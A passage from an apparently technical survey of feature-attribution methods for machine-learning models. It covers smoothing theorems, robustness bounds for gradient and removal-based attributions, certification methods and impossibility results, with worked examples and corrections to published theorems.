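The proof compares $x$ with the input where the attribution's prediction differs most from its prediction at $x$. The two predictions differ by $A$ and the true changes in output differ by at most $B+B'$, so by the triangle inequality the errors at the two inputs sum to at least $A-B-B'$. Squaring and averaging gives the bound.

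The theorem as printed omits the condition $A \ge B+B'$. For the model $f(x)=x$ with the constant attribution 1, $A=0$ and $B=B'=r$, so the formula would require an infidelity of $r^2$ even though the attribution is always exact.

The ripple $0.01\sin(100x)$, now taken as the whole model, illustrates the bound. Its gradient is $\cos(100x)$. With $I=1$, $x=0$ and $r=\pi/100$ (about 0.03), $A=2$ and $B+B'$ is at most 0.03, so the gradient's infidelity is at least 0.97 somewhere within that radius. SmoothGrad with noise 0.05 returns almost exactly 0 everywhere. Its infidelity is at most about 0.0004, since lowering the input by 1 cannot change the output by more than 0.02. Smoothing removes nearly all of both the sensitivity and the infidelity here, because the ripple that makes the gradient jump has almost no effect on how much the output changes when the input is lowered by 1.

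### What smoothing guarantees

Two theorems by Yeh and colleagues generalise this. They replace an attribution with its average over nearby inputs, weighted by a kernel $k$:

$$\phi_k(f,x)=\int \phi(f,z)\,k(x,z)\,dz .$$

SmoothGrad is the case where the kernel is Gaussian and $\phi$ is the gradient. Their robustness theorem bounds the max-sensitivity of the smoothed attribution at $x$ by the kernel-weighted average of the original attribution's max-sensitivity at the inputs $z$. This holds because shifting $x$ shifts every input in the average by the same amount, and an average can't change by more than the average of the largest changes. The proof requires weights that sum to 1 and a kernel with the same shape everywhere.

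However, the comparison is with the neighbours rather than with the original attribution at $x$. For the ReLU at $x=0.15$, every input within 0.1 has slope 1, so the gradient's max-sensitivity at that radius is 0. SmoothGrad with noise 0.1 also draws on inputs beyond the kink at 0, so its max-sensitivity is about 0.24. Smoothing spreads a jump in the gradient over the surrounding inputs, so the attributions at some of them become less stable.

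The theorem on infidelity needs two ratios. Write $\Delta_I(z)=f(z)-f(z-I)$ and average over both the perturbations and the kernel:

$$C_1=\frac{\mathbb E_{I,z}\big[(\Delta_I(z)-\Delta_I(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb E_{I,z}\big[(I^\top\phi(z)-\Delta_I(x))^2\big]},\qquad
C_2=\frac{\mathbb E_I\big[(\mathbb E_z[I^\top\phi(z)-\Delta_I(x)])^2\big]}{\mathbb E_{I,z}\big[(I^\top\phi(z)-\Delta_I(x))^2\big]} .$$

Yeh and colleagues take the largest value of each ratio over all $x$. $C_1$ is small when the model responds to a perturbation in much the same way across the neighbourhood while the attribution's predictions vary. $C_2$ never exceeds 1, and it is small when predictions from different neighbours err in opposite directions and cancel. The theorem states that

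$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi_k,f,x)\;\le\;\frac{C_2}{1-2\sqrt{C_1}}\int \mathrm{INFD}(\phi,f,z)\,k(x,z)\,dz .$$

The printed condition, $C_1\le1/\sqrt2$, cannot be right because the denominator is positive only when $C_1<1/4$. The argument can be repaired by applying the triangle inequality to root-mean-square errors instead of expanding the square. The denominator then becomes $(1-\sqrt{C_1})^2$, and the result holds for every $C_1$ below 1.

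Smoothing lowers the infidelity if the factor is below 1 and the average infidelity of the neighbours is close to that of $x$. For the ripple with noise 0.05, $C_1$ is at most about 0.003 and $C_2$ about 0.0008, so the guaranteed reduction is more than a thousandfold. If the attribution predicts the effect of every perturbation exactly, then $I^\top\phi(z)=\Delta_I(z)$, so the two expressions in $C_1$ are the same, $C_1=1$, and neither version of the theorem applies. This is expected, because an exact attribution has no errors for smoothing to cancel.

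### The reported improvements

Yeh and colleagues tested smoothing on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and larger ones (ImageNet), averaging results over 50 images. They smoothed uniformly over pixel changes of up to 0.2 and measured max-sensitivity over changes of up to 0.1. They perturbed images by subtracting the whole digit, plus noise, for attributions read as slopes, and by blanking out random squares for attributions read as shares.

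| Data and attribution | Max-sensitivity, before and after smoothing | Infidelity, before and after smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, gradient (slopes) | 0.86, 0.23 | 4.12, 1.84 |
| MNIST, IG (slopes) | 0.77, 0.22 | 2.75, 1.52 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient (shares) | 1.15, 1.15 | 15.99, 13.94 |
| ImageNet, gradient (shares) | 1.16, 0.59 | 0.25, 0.24 |

The gains from smoothing are large on MNIST and uneven elsewhere. All of them were measured under large perturbations, so they do not show that smoothing brings an attribution closer to the model's behaviour under small changes. Yeh and colleagues also rescaled each attribution by its best constant factor before computing infidelity, so the scores reflect the relative sizes of the feature values in an attribution, not their overall scale.

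The attribution that minimises infidelity for blanked-out squares had an infidelity of 0.04 on ImageNet, far below the other methods, but its max-sensitivity of 1.33 was the highest of any method tested on those images. So the most faithful attribution need not be robust, even when moderate smoothing improves both fidelity and robustness. As the smoothing radius on MNIST increased from 0.1 to 2.0, sensitivity kept falling, while infidelity fell at first and then rose, as it does for the sine.

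Changing the model can also improve both measures. If the Hessian's norm is at most $L$, the gradient's infidelity is at most $L^2\,\mathbb E\|I\|^4/2$ and the gradient changes at a rate of at most $L$, so lower curvature tightens both bounds. On a digit classifier trained to resist adversarial inputs, the gradient's max-sensitivity was 0.21, against 2.32 on an ordinary classifier, and its infidelity was 0.36, against 2.42. The theory offered for this does not prove that such training lowers curvature. It shows that a penalty on slope and curvature is an upper bound on the extra loss an adversary can cause, but reducing that loss does not necessarily reduce the bound.

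A small human study suggests that the perturbation should match the user's question. Sixteen people saw images of a bird or a frog beside a caption, and judged from an attribution whether the classifier relied on the picture or the caption. They were right 88 per cent of the time with the attribution that minimises infidelity for perturbations that remove one half of the image. With the gradient, SmoothGrad and IG, they were right between 47 and 53 per cent of the time, which is close to chance.

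### No explanation fits every neighbourhood

Han and colleagues place eight methods in one framework. Each method fits a simple model $g$, usually linear, to $f$ over some neighbourhood of $x_0$ with some loss, and reports the coefficients. SmoothGrad uses Gaussian noise around the input, the gradient uses the same kind of noise shrunk towards zero, IG uses scaled-down copies of the input, and LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion switch features off. These differences would explain why the methods disagree so much. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

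From this framework Han and colleagues derive a "no free lunch" theorem. Let $\mathcal G$ be the set of simple models and $\ell(f,g,x)$ the loss at input $x$. The distance from $f$ to the set is the worst loss of the best simple model over all possible inputs:

$$d(f,\mathcal G)=\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\;\max_{x\in\mathcal X}\;\ell(f,g,x).$$

If an explanation $g^*$ has a loss of at most $\epsilon$ throughout some neighbourhood of $x_0$, then by the theorem there is another neighbourhood of $x_0$ in which its largest loss is at least $d(f,\mathcal G)$.

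To prove this, let $x_{\mathrm{adv}}$ be the input where $g^*$ has its largest loss, and let the new neighbourhood be the line segment from $x_0$ to $x_{\mathrm{adv}}$, sampled uniformly. The segment contains $x_{\mathrm{adv}}$, so the largest loss of $g^*$ on it equals its largest loss over all inputs. That loss is at least $d(f,\mathcal G)$, the smallest maximum loss that any simple model can achieve. For discrete inputs, the neighbourhood can consist of just the two endpoints.

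In this example, the product model has features between 0 and 1, the loss is absolute error, and $\mathcal G$ is the set of linear functions with an intercept. The best of these is $x_1/2+x_2/2-1/4$, which is off by $1/4$ at all four corners, so $d(f,\mathcal G)=1/4$. The gradient at $(1,1)$ corresponds to $g^*=x_1+x_2-1$, whose error is $(1-x_1)(1-x_2)$. This is at most 0.01 when both features are within 0.1 of 1, but it reaches 1 at $(0,0)$. The adversarial neighbourhood is therefore the line from $(1,1)$ to $(0,0)$, the same line along which IG averages. The best overall function is still less accurate than $g^*$ at $(1,1)$, where it is off by $1/4$ and $g^*$ is exact.

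The proof never uses $\epsilon$, so the theorem holds for bad explanations as well as good ones. The theorem shows that when $f$ lies outside $\mathcal G$, no single explanation can stay below a fixed loss in every neighbourhood. If $f$ is in $\mathcal G$, the distance is 0 and the theorem rules nothing out. The theorem doesn't show that an explanation fails anywhere a user would look, because $x_{\mathrm{adv}}$ can be as far away as the input space allows and may never occur in practice. Proving that an explanation fails in the neighbourhood of interest requires stronger assumptions, such as completeness and linearity. The theorem also doesn't restrict a method that is given the neighbourhood and fits a new explanation each time.

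The statement does not involve robustness, but the two are connected when the loss is the squared distance between gradients and $\mathcal G$ is the set of linear functions. Then $g^*$ has the same gradient at every input, so its attribution is constant and has a Lipschitz constant of 0. The distance $d(f,\mathcal G)$ is the smallest worst-case squared error that such an attribution can have.

Han and colleagues explained a neural network that predicts life expectancy from 20 features of a country. For 100 test cases, they altered the features that each method ranked lowest, which should matter least. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion and IG did best when these features were set to zero, while SmoothGrad and the gradient did best when noise was added. The choice of perturbation in a benchmark therefore largely determines which method scores best.

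Han and colleagues recommend methods that recover $f$ exactly whenever $f$ is simple enough. For continuous inputs, this favours the gradient and SmoothGrad over IG, because for a linear model with baseline 0, IG returns each weight times its feature's value rather than the weight itself. This objection to IG is partly about units, since those products are correct as shares of the output. Their case against methods that switch features off is stronger. For $\sin(\pi x)$ at $x=1$ with baseline 0, such methods use only the outputs at $x=0$ and $x=1$. Both are 0, so these methods cannot distinguish the model from one that always returns 0.

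### Measuring and managing the conflict

If fidelity and robustness conflict for a given model, one option is to set the balance explicitly. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, choose attributions for a set of inputs $x_n$ by minimising

$$\lambda_F\sum_n\|\phi(x_n)-\nabla f(x_n)\|^2+\lambda_R\sum_{n,m}s_{nm}\,\|\phi(x_n)-\phi(x_m)\|^2 ,$$

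where $s_{nm}$ says how similar two inputs are and the user sets the weights $\lambda_F$ and $\lambda_R$. They add terms for simplicity and for similar values on similar features. For inputs not known in advance, they show that a version of the problem is equivalent to Gaussian process regression, a standard way of fitting smooth functions to data.

The main experiments treat all pairs of inputs as equally similar, so the optimal attribution is the gradient moved a fixed fraction of the way towards the average gradient. SmoothGrad does not do this, and in some cases more noise made it less faithful without making it more robust. For a sum of cubes, this happens because averaging the slope $3x^2$ over noise gives $3x^2+3\sigma^2$, which shifts every attribution by the same amount and leaves the differences between them unchanged. For a sum of exponentials, smoothing multiplies every slope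 by $e^{\sigma^2/2}$, or 1.65 when $\sigma=1$, which worsens both fidelity and robustness. These results depend on an unusually broad idea of robustness, in which even distant inputs should have similar attributions.

Decker and Tresp (2026), in *Towards Quantifying Incompatibilities in Evaluation Metrics for Feature Attributions*, introduce an index of how strongly two evaluation criteria conflict at a given input, and an eigenvector analysis that locates the conflict within the attribution. They apply both to image classifiers. The product model illustrates the kind of conflict such an analysis can reveal. Moving an amount $t$ of credit from one feature to the other leaves the infidelity for removing both features unchanged, but adds $2\sigma^2t^2$ to the infidelity under noise when the starting point is the gradient. The conflict is over how to split the credit between the two features,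 which removing both together cannot detect.

Measures can even rank attributions in opposite orders. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) constructs a model with four on-off features whose output is 20 when all are on and never falls when a feature is switched on. It compares infidelity for removing one feature at random with two measures that use only an attribution's top two features. Sufficiency is the drop in output when only those two are kept, so lower is better, and comprehensiveness is the drop when those two are removed, so higher is better.

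| Attribution | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(12,3,2,1)$ | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| $(2,4,3,1)$ | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| $(2,1,4,3)$ | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The attribution with a perfect infidelity score is the worst on the other two measures. It correctly indicates that removing the first feature alone lowers the output by 12, but keeping only the first two features gives an output of just 1. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* earlier compared faithfulness measures on tabular data.

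Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement unless it comes with a statement of what the explanation claims, which changes test that claim, and how to combine the results. These choices have to be justified by how the explanation will be used. Their example is the notice that US lenders must send to rejected applicants, stating the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to the risk score, though neither adds anything alone, while late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. The Shapley value splits the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons names late payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either the short history or the high credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. Ranking factors by the effect of changing each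 one alone would solve this case but fail when either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty. Fixing only one of them would then change nothing, so the notice would mention neither.

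## Proven guarantees of robustness and their cost in fidelity

For several attribution methods, researchers have proved upper bounds on how much the attribution can change. An attribution that is always zero satisfies every such bound, so the value of a guarantee depends on how much fidelity the method keeps. Not all papers with these guarantees measure fidelity.

### Lipschitz bounds for SmoothGrad and C-LIME

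*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* introduces C-LIME, a variant of LIME that fits a linear function to the model's outputs on inputs with added Gaussian noise, without weighting the samples or selecting features first. With unlimited samples, its coefficients equal SmoothGrad's, so a bound for one method also applies to the other.

The bound assumes that the model's gradient has length at most $G$. SmoothGrad averages gradients with bell-shaped weights centred on the input. Moving the input a distance $t$ shifts these weights, so the two averages use the same gradients with different weights and differ by at most $G$ times the total difference in weight. For Gaussian noise this total is at most $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,t/\sigma$, which gives the corrected Lipschitz constant of about $0.8\,G/\sigma$. The published proof includes only half of the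 difference in weight, which is why it gives the smaller constant of $0.5\,G/\sigma$.

The argument does not depend on curvature, so the bound also holds for ReLU networks. However, a smaller Lipschitz constant requires wider noise, which can reduce fidelity. For the model $|x|$, noise of 0.1 gives a constant of 8.0, and at a distance of 0.1 from the kink the attribution differs from the true slope by 0.32. Noise of 1 lowers the constant to 0.8 but raises that error to 0.92.

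The guarantee also applies to the exact average, while software averages a finite sample. If the noise draws stay fixed, an average of $n$ slopes of a single ReLU still jumps by $1/n$ whenever one of the noisy copies of the input crosses the kink. The number of samples SmoothGrad needs for a given accuracy grows only logarithmically with the number of features. For C-LIME, which uses outputs instead of gradients, the proven sample size grows at least in proportion to the number of features.

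In practice far fewer samples were enough. The experiments used small networks that predict bankruptcy among 10,503 Polish companies and purchases in 12,330 online shopping sessions. The largest difference between a test case's explanation and those of ten close neighbours approached zero as the number of samples grew, levelling off at about 200 samples for SmoothGrad. But the noise and the rescaled features both had a standard deviation of 1, so each explanation averaged over a region about as wide as the data. The experiments did not test whether the explanations still described the model near the input.

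### Bounds for methods that remove features

Shapley values and occlusion use no gradients. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, gave a single analysis of such methods. It extended earlier work such as *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022), which connects the stability of explanations to the smoothness of the model. Lin and colleagues split each method into a removal rule, which produces an output for each of the $2^d$ sets of features, and a summary, which combines those outputs into attributions. Their bound has one factor for each part:

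$$\|\phi(f,x)-\phi(f,y)\|\;\le\; g_{\text{removal}}\cdot h_{\text{summary}}\cdot\|x-y\| .$$

The guarantees assume that the model's output has a Lipschitz constant $K$ and is at most $B$ in size. If absent features take baseline values, or values drawn independently of the input (the interventional rule), then $g=K$, because moving the input changes only the features that remain, and averaging over the others cannot amplify the change.

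Under the conditional rule, moving the input also changes the distribution of the missing features, and $g$ rises to $K+2BM$. Here $M$ limits how fast that distribution can change, measured by total variation distance (half the total difference between two densities). For some data no finite $M$ exists, and the theorem then gives no bound. For Gaussian data, Lin and colleagues give a formula for $M$. With two standardised features, it gives 1.54 at a correlation of 0.9 and 4.99 at 0.99. A direct calculation gives 0.82 and 2.80, so the formula overestimates $M$, but $M$ does grow as the features become more dependent.

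The second factor depends on how the summary weights the outputs. A Shapley value is a weighted average of differences between two outputs. If no output changes by more than $D$, no difference changes by more than $2D$, and a vector of $d$ such entries changes by at most $2\sqrt d\,D$. The same bound holds for occlusion and for the Banzhaf value, which averages a feature's marginal contribution over all sets of the other features with equal weight. RISE scores a feature by the average output over random masks that keep it, without taking differences, so its factor is $\sqrt d$.

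| Summary | Factor $h$ | Spectral norm for $d=10$ | Score per feature, $x_1x_2x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$ | Score per feature, model that always returns 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | $2\sqrt d$ | 3.32 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | $2\sqrt d$ | 0.45 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Banzhaf value | $2\sqrt d$ | 0.06 | 1/4 | 0 |
| RISE | $\sqrt d$ | 0.10 | 1/4 | 1 |

RISE has the smaller factor, but it gives credit to every feature of a model that ignores its input.

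The spectral norm compares the change in the attribution with the combined change (the root of the sum of squares) in all $2^d$ outputs. Lin and colleagues prove that the Shapley value has the smallest norm among summaries that are complete and keep each attribution between the feature's smallest and largest marginal contributions. If completeness is replaced by the requirement that features with equal contributions get equal attributions, the Banzhaf value has the smallest norm.

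The Banzhaf value's norm, $2^{1-d/2}$, also gives it a smaller factor than the theorem's $2\sqrt d$. If each output moves by at most $D$, the combined change is at most $2^{d/2}D$, and multiplying this by the norm gives $2D$. The factor is therefore 2 for any number of features, whereas $2\sqrt d$ is 56 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. The same step does not help the Shapley value, because its norm falls too slowly as $d$ grows. However, the Banzhaf value is not complete. Its shares of $x_1x_2x_3$ add up to $3/4$, although the output rises by 1.

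A second theorem bounds how much the attribution can change when the input stays fixed and another model $f'$ replaces the model $f$. The change is at most $h$ times the largest difference between the two models' outputs. This largest difference is over all possible inputs under the baseline and interventional rules, but only over inputs that occur in the data under the conditional rule.

Suppose two features are always equal in the data and average 0, and one model returns $x_1$ while another returns $x_2$. The models agree on all real inputs. At $(1,1)$ with baseline 0, the Shapley values are $(1,0)$ for the first model and $(0,1)$ for the second, while the conditional rule gives $(1/2,1/2)$ for both. This makes the conditional rule harder to fool. As Lin and colleagues recount, Slack and colleagues built models that hide their reliance on a sensitive feature from LIME and SHAP, and Frye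 and colleagues showed that the conditional rule can reveal this reliance. But in this example, an auditor cannot learn from the conditional rule which of the two features a model uses.

In experiments on wine-quality data and MNIST, Shapley values changed less under input noise when the network had been trained with stronger weight decay, which tends to lower $K$. Removal-based attributions also passed the test of replacing trained weights with random ones, losing their resemblance to the originals faster than IG did on the wine data. Lin and colleagues call their bounds overly conservative in many cases, because $K$ describes the worst behaviour anywhere in the input space. They also conclude that neither factor can become very small for a meaningful attribution, so an attribution's robustness depends largely on the model's.

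### Certificates from smoothing

A certificate avoids the worst-case constant by guaranteeing robustness at a single input. Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, average an attribution over a ball of radius $r$ around the input. Unlike their 2023 bound, this method needs neither a locally linear attribution nor second derivatives.

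Let $h$ be the smoothed attribution, and suppose the original attribution is never longer than $G$. An attacker who moves the input by up to $\epsilon$ slides the ball. This changes $h$ by at most $a=G\,V_U/V_S$, where $V_S$ is the volume of the ball and $V_U$ is the volume that lies in exactly one of the two balls. Wang and Kong state that the cosine of the angle between the old and new attributions, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, is at least

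$$\frac{\|h\|}{\sqrt{\|h\|^2+a^2}} .$$

This is the cosine for a change at right angles to $h$. A change with a component opposite to $h$ can turn the vector further. The correct minimum cosine is $\sqrt{1-a^2/\|h\|^2}$ when $a<\|h\|$, and otherwise there is no guarantee. For example, a one-feature model can have slope 1 between $-1$ and 0, slope $-0.9$ between 0 and 1, and slope $-1$ between 1 and 2. With $r=\epsilon=1$, its smoothed gradient is 0.05 at $x=0$ and $-0.95$ at $x=1$. The cosine between these gradients is $-1$, but the printed theorem guarantees at least 0.05.

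The correction matters most for images, because balls in high dimensions overlap very little. Since $\|h\|$ cannot exceed $G$, a certificate can be valid only if $V_U<V_S$. For a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, this holds only if $\epsilon$ is below about $r/288$. A larger radius tightens the certificate, but Wang and Kong note that as the radius goes to infinity, the smoothed attribution becomes the same at every input.

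Their experiments do not depend on the theorem. Under attack, smoothing raised the rank correlation between the original and attacked IG maps from 0.17 to 0.38 on an ordinary network. On three networks trained for robustness, it lowered the correlation, in one case from 0.51 to 0.45. They checked quality with a pointing test, which arranges several images in a grid and measures the share of positive attribution that falls on the image of the right class. Plain IG scored 0.402 and the uniformly smoothed version 0.409. Smoothing did no harm by this measure, which reflects where the attribution falls but not whether its values are right.

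Certificates for whole images date back to 2019, when Levine, Singla and Feizi bounded the overlap between the top-ranked pixels before and after an attack. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify each pixel separately. They label the top $K$ per cent of pixels in an attribution map "important" and the rest "unimportant". They repeat this for many noisy copies of the image and certify a pixel's label if it occurs in more than a fraction $\tau$ of the copies. Otherwise they abstain.

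If a label occurs in a fraction $p$ of the noisy copies, moving the image a distance $t$ can reduce that fraction to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-t/\sigma)$ at worst, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The label therefore keeps its majority within the radius

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau).$$

Only the majority label is guaranteed to stay the same within this radius. The theorem that Anani and colleagues rely on is slightly too strong, because it states that the certified output also stays the same. With $\tau=0.75$, a fraction of 0.76 can fall to 0.51, and the method would then abstain.

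The method works with any attribution method and any network, but it discards the sizes of the attributions. The main experiments used $\sigma=0.15$ and $\tau=0.75$, which give $R=0.10$. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of that size spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image alters each value by about 0.00026, a fifteenth of the smallest step in an ordinary image file. The noisy copies that determine the labels are typically about 58 away from the image, nearly 600 times the certified radius. The certified map therefore describes how the network responds to very noisy versions of the photograph, but its guarantee covers only much smaller changes.

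Anani and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 images. They could certify almost no pixels for the gradient, IG and similar methods when attributions were computed at the input layer. RISE had the most certified pixels, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. Deleting the pixels certified as important at the input layer also reduced the network's confidence most steeply for these two methods. On this evidence, the methods that were easiest to certify at that layer were also among the most faithful.

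### Soft stability certifies the prediction

In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) instead certify how stable a prediction is when more features are revealed. They keep the input fixed, show the model only the features with the highest attributions, and record the predicted class. Then they reveal a few more features and check whether the class changes. In one example, the network recognises a loggerhead sea turtle from the patches of a photograph that LIME selects, but predicts "coral reef" when three more patches are revealed.

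Let $S$ be the selected features and $x_S$ the input with everything else hidden. The stability rate at radius $r$ is

$$\tau_r=\Pr_{S'}\big[\text{class}(x_{S'})=\text{class}(x_S)\big],$$

where $S'$ is drawn uniformly from all the sets that contain $S$ and at most $r$ further features. An older property, hard stability, requires the class to stay the same for every such set. The turtle explanation has it only up to a radius of 2.

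The stability rate measures whether the prediction stays the same when more features are revealed, not whether the attribution stays the same when the input changes. Suppose a model returns $x_1+x_2$ and predicts "yes" when the total is at least 0.5. With baseline $(0,0)$, IG ranks the first feature highest at $(1.01,1)$ and the second highest at $(1,1.01)$, so a tiny change in the input changes which feature is selected. But either feature alone gives a "yes", and revealing the other doesn't change it, so the stability rate is 1 at both inputs.

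Conversely, for $x_1-x_2$ with the same threshold, the gradient $(1,-1)$ is exact and identical at every input, but the stability rate at $(1,1)$ is only $1/2$ at radius 1. The first feature alone gives a "yes", and revealing the second changes it to a "no".

To estimate $\tau_r$, Jin and colleagues draw random sets and count how often the class stays the same. By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the number of samples is at least

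$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $\varepsilon=\delta=0.05$, this requires 738 samples, for any number of features and any model. If the class stays the same in every sample, 59 samples are enough to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that at most 5 per cent of the sets change it. Jin and colleagues call this a certificate of hard stability, but it does not rule out exceptions. If an explanation selects 49 of 196 patches, there are 529,544 ways to reveal up to three more, and about 26,000 of them could still change the class.

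The older method, MuS, rules out exceptions, but its guarantee applies to a smoothed classifier, which averages the scores obtained when each feature is kept with probability $\lambda$. Revealing a feature changes a class score by at most $\lambda$, so the gap between the top two classes can shrink by up to $2\lambda$ per feature. Since that gap is at most 1, the largest radius that can be certified is $1/(2\lambda)$ revealed features. With $\lambda=0.25$, the limit is two features, and this much smoothing substantially reduced the classifiers' accuracy.

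Jin and colleagues' method works without smoothing, but they found that mild smoothing ($\lambda\ge0.5$) often raised the stability rate with little loss of accuracy. They prove that smoothing improves a lower bound on the rate, because an effect that requires $k$ features together shrinks by a factor of $\lambda^k$. The proof holds the distance to the decision boundary fixed, although smoothing can change that too. The shrinkage also reduces fidelity. At $\lambda=0.5$, the smoothed model keeps half of each single-feature effect but only a quarter of an interaction such as $x_1x_2$, so an explanation of the smoothed model understates how much the original relies on combinations of features.

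The experiments used 2,000 ImageNet images and 10,653 tweets, and treated the top quarter of features as the explanation. On images, LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than gradient-based methods, and all of them did better than a random selection. On tweets, the methods had similar stability rates. The sampling certificates remained informative at radii far larger than MuS can certify.

A high rate does not guarantee a good explanation. Selecting every feature gives a rate of 1, since there are no more features to reveal. The definition also compares predictions with the model's prediction from the selected features rather than its prediction from the full input. Suppose a model predicts "yes" when at least 40 of its 100 features are present. If ten features are selected, the prediction is "no" and stays "no" when any 20 more are added, but the prediction for the full input is "yes".

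### When robustness is free

Tan and Tian prove that if a model is robust, its explanations are robust too. For a model that is not robust, they prove that averaging it over nearby inputs makes the explanations strictly more robust, but argue that it may also make them less faithful. They prove this trade-off for SmoothGrad and report evidence for it from six explanation methods and four network architectures. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* describes a similar trade-off when the randomness of training varies instead of the input. Stronger smoothing makes the maps more stable across training runs but less like the plain gradient.

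Tan and Tian's claim needs the word "may", because smoothing improved both robustness and fidelity for the ripple $0.01\sin(100x)$ when fidelity concerned large changes. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) reports similarly mixed results for a smoothing method called MeTFA. In standard tests, which add or delete the highest-ranked pixels, faithfulness fell slightly for two of the explanation methods, but versions of the tests designed to be robust showed a clear gain. *Directly Optimizing Explanations for Desired Properties* (2024) concludes from the literature that the desired properties of explanations sometimes support one another but more often conflict.

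Whether attributions can be robust without losing fidelity depends on what makes the model robust. Lin and colleagues note that methods which remove features need only an output that changes slowly, while gradient methods need a gradient that changes slowly. A small, rapid ripple in the output therefore leaves the Shapley value stable but makes the gradient unstable. Similarly, a classifier can resist attacks on its predictions and still have fragile gradient maps. In *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, Chen tested the common belief that the two kinds of robustness go together and found that they do not.

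In *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, Chen, Guo and colleagues propose R2ET, a training method that targets explanations directly, and a measure of how stable the highest-ranked features are. *Robust Ranking Explanations* (2023) reports that explanations of models trained with R2ET were at least about as faithful as those of other models on three standard measures. These measures compare each explanation with the model it explains, so the result does not show that a model trained without R2ET would have had the same explanations.

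### Whether a certificate implies correctness

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robustness should help uncover explanations that accurately reflect a model's reasoning, and that insights deserve more trust when they hold across several robust explanations. It acknowledges that the result may depend on how one measures faithfulness.

The pixel certificates show that robust attributions are not always correct. When Anani and colleagues computed attributions at the network's last spatial layer instead of its input, the gradient and a variant called guided backpropagation had the highest share of certified pixels. On ResNet-18, however, both produced almost the same grid-like pattern for every image and did no better than chance in the pointing test. Agreement between the two methods would therefore not have been evidence that either was right. Deleting their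 certified pixels sharply lowered the network's confidence, which a deletion test would count as faithfulness, but Anani and colleagues suspect this happened because removing pixels in a grid disrupts the network.

A certificate becomes informative about correctness when someone has also measured the error at one input. Suppose the attribution has Lipschitz constant $L$ and the gradient changes at a rate of at most $H$. By the triangle inequality, the errors at two inputs satisfy

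$$e(y)\;\le\; e(x)+(L+H)\,\|x-y\| .$$

For the product model $x_1x_2$, $H=1$, and half the gradient has $L=1/2$. Its error at $(0.2,0)$ is 0.1, so its error within a distance of 0.1 of that point is at most 0.25. The certificate supplies $L$, but the measured error and the bound $H$ on the model's curvature have to come from elsewhere, and no finite $H$ exists near a ReLU kink. As Anani and colleagues describe it, a 2024 method by Dhurandhar and colleagues certifies fidelity directly by looking for the region around an input in which an explanation keeps a required level of fidelity.

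## Why complete attributions cannot stay constant where the model is linear

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Its input space divides into regions, and on region $i$ the output is $w_i^\top x+b_i$, with weights $w_i$ and a bias $b_i$. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) proves that, in general, an attribution for piecewise-linear models cannot have both completeness and a property it calls weak dependence. An attribution has weak dependence if, within each region, it is constant and depends only on that region's weights and bias. A user might expect the attribution to be constant there because the slopes are.

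The gradient has weak dependence, since it equals $w_i$ throughout region $i$. Cong, Chu and colleagues (2019), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs*, give the case for wanting it: a single linear classifier handles every input in a region, so the feature weights in the explanation should be the same for all of them. (The probabilities a classifier reports do curve within a region, because of the softmax function that produces them. Weak dependence concerns the scores before that step.)

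In the published NeurIPS (2019) reviews of Srinivas and Fleuret's paper, one reviewer objected that an explanation that stays constant within each linear region can jump when the input crosses from one region to the next. The gradient of $\max(0,x)$, for example, jumps at $x=0$. The complete attribution with baseline 0 is $\max(0,x)$, which has no jump but increases throughout the region $x>0$.

### The short proof

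Suppose an attribution is complete with baseline $x'$ and constant on some region. Its entries then have the same sum $c$ at every input in the region, so completeness gives $f(x)=f(x')+c$ there, and the model is constant too. A complete attribution therefore has to vary on any region where the model is linear with non-zero slope.

This argument needs only one model and one region. It applies even to the linear model $f(x)=x$, whose complete attribution with baseline 0 is $x$.

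Where the model is flat, a complete attribution can be constant without being zero. The network $1-\max(0,1-x)$, which Sundararajan and colleagues used to motivate IG, is flat at $x=2$, but completeness still requires an attribution of 1 there. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) turn this into a second impossibility by showing that completeness contradicts the rule that a feature gets zero whenever the model's output doesn't depend on it near the input. Their model returns 1 when $x_1\ge0$ and 0 otherwise, with a baseline to the left of the step. Far to the right of the step, the output doesn't depend on either feature locally, so both attributions should be zero, but completeness requires them to sum to 1.

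### Counting parameters

Srinivas and Fleuret proved their result for a much broader notion of completeness, in which the entries need not sum to anything. There only has to be some fixed rule $R$ that recovers the output from the attribution and the input,

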